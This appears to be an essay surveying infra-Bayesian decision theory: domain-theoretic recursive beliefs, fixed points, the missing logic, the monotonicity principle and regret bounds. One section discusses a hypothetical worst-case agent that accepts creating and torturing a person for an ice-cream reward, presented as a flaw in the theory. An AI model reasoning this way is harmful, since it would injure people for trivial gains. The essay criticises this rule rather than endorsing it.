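In 2021 Appel connected these beliefs to *domain theory*, which computer scientists use to define what recursive programs mean. A domain is a partial order of states of information in which every increasing sequence has a least upper bound.

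Suppose Ana has beliefs about the weather and about Ben's beliefs, which are about the weather and Ana's beliefs. The space of possible beliefs is then defined in terms of itself. Domain theory constructs this space in stages, starting with beliefs about the weather, then adding beliefs about the other person's beliefs about the weather, and so on.

This works if the beliefs about any well-behaved domain themselves form a well-behaved domain. Ordinary probability distributions are hard to use here because they don't preserve a domain's lattice-like structure. Appel proved that infra-Bayesian beliefs preserve enough of this structure, for a class of domains that includes the data types of the programming language Haskell. So any recursive definition built from these beliefs and the standard operations on data types has a least solution.

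Appel later applied the same idea to processes that repeat. Suppose a machine that works today will work tomorrow with probability 0.9, and a broken machine is working again the next day with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Starting from complete ignorance, we can calculate the range for the probability that the machine works:

| Day | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
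| 2 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.844 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.833 |

The limit is the least fixed point in the information order. If the machine never changed, every belief about it would be a fixed point, and the least would be complete ignorance. Heitzig's oracle also returns a least fixed point, but in an order where smaller sets are lower, so the result is the smallest consistent set instead of the largest. Heitzig extends the method to sets of distributions and shows that a fixed, finite family of polytopes can approximate every answer, so the computation always ends.

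Little seems to have been built on the domain-theory results apart from Appel's follow-up, but computer scientists have separately developed similar mathematics. *Just Previsions* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2026) studies a broad class of order-preserving functions that assign values to payoffs. Some of these functions model programs that combine chance with unpredictable choices. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) adapts existing methods for probabilistic programs to create a Haskell-based language for credal sets. In this language, an uncertain coin is a variable whose probability the program does not specify.

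### The missing logic

An infra-Bayesian logic would build complicated beliefs from simple ones, using intersection for "and" and the meet for "or". The researchers who attempted one said they had found no working semantics, meaning no satisfactory way to assign a belief to every formula.

Continuity is a basic obstacle. Kosoy and Appel define expected values only for payoffs that vary continuously, and linking one belief to another requires the second to vary continuously with what the first is about. Intersection can break this requirement. For example, the statements "the particle is at exactly 0" and "the particle is at exactly t" agree when t is 0 but contradict each other for every other t, however close to 0. Their conjunction therefore jumps from a contradiction to a definite belief when t reaches 0.

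### The monotonicity principle

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the universe. Such an agent cares about which computations the universe runs, including those that amount to a person's experiences. In the original theory, a belief that allows some possibility also allows every version of that possibility in which more computations are running.

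An agent that plans for the worst must therefore assume that any computation it dislikes may already be running, so it acts as if running more computations could never make things worse. This is the *monotonicity principle*, and it implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the problem using an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them. Suppose the torture is worth −100, however many copies of it exist, and the ice cream is worth 1. If the agent refuses, the worst case is that an identical torture is already happening somewhere unseen, for a total of −100. If it accepts, the worst case is −99, so it accepts. The essay argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism to any infra-Bayesian agent for which additional copies of an experience matter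 less and less.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy conjectured that this matters for learning but did not know whether it was necessary, and was not proposing to build a powerful AI on these assumptions. The reply correctly limits the objection, since an agent that could rule out hidden copies would refuse the offer, but the original form of physicalism still has the problem.

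*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by starting from the possibilities in which the fewest computations are running. As a result, narrowing a belief about programs and physics can add possibilities to the agent's conclusions about what is running. This could not happen in the original theory, where the map from beliefs to conclusions was monotone. For example, suppose a program could output 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that physics does not depend on it, so the program is not running. An agent that knows the output is 1 concludes that the program is running, which the less informed agent had ruled out.

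### Guarantees without lattices

The main guarantees for infra-Bayesian learning are bounds on regret, which come from convex geometry. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) discusses hypotheses that recommend one action in each state and place no constraints on the outcomes of the others. Each hypothesis requires only that a certain average be at least some number if the agent takes the recommended action. The distributions that meet this requirement are all those on one side of a flat boundary.

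*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis puts the probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, an agent that buys heads tickets has no regret as long as the tickets pay at least 30 cents on average. The agent does not have to match the best strategy in hindsight, which would be harder. Shrinking a set never lowers its worst-case value, but this follows directly from taking a minimum, and the paper's regret bounds need no theorem about lattices, closure operators or fixed points.

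The results of Aryal and colleagues would also survive the removal test. When their agent cannot assign odds to two beliefs, it combines them by taking the union of the sets, but the value of a bet is then just the lower of two numbers. The agent needs to store only the corners of each set because updating maps straight lines to straight lines, which is again a geometric fact.

Appel's theorem about recursive beliefs depends on order theory, though no known learning algorithm uses the theorem. Order theory also explains the monotonicity principle, which follows from beliefs being closed under adding computations. There are still no regret bounds for physicalist agents, so nobody yet knows whether learning requires the monotone map that was dropped in the newer version.
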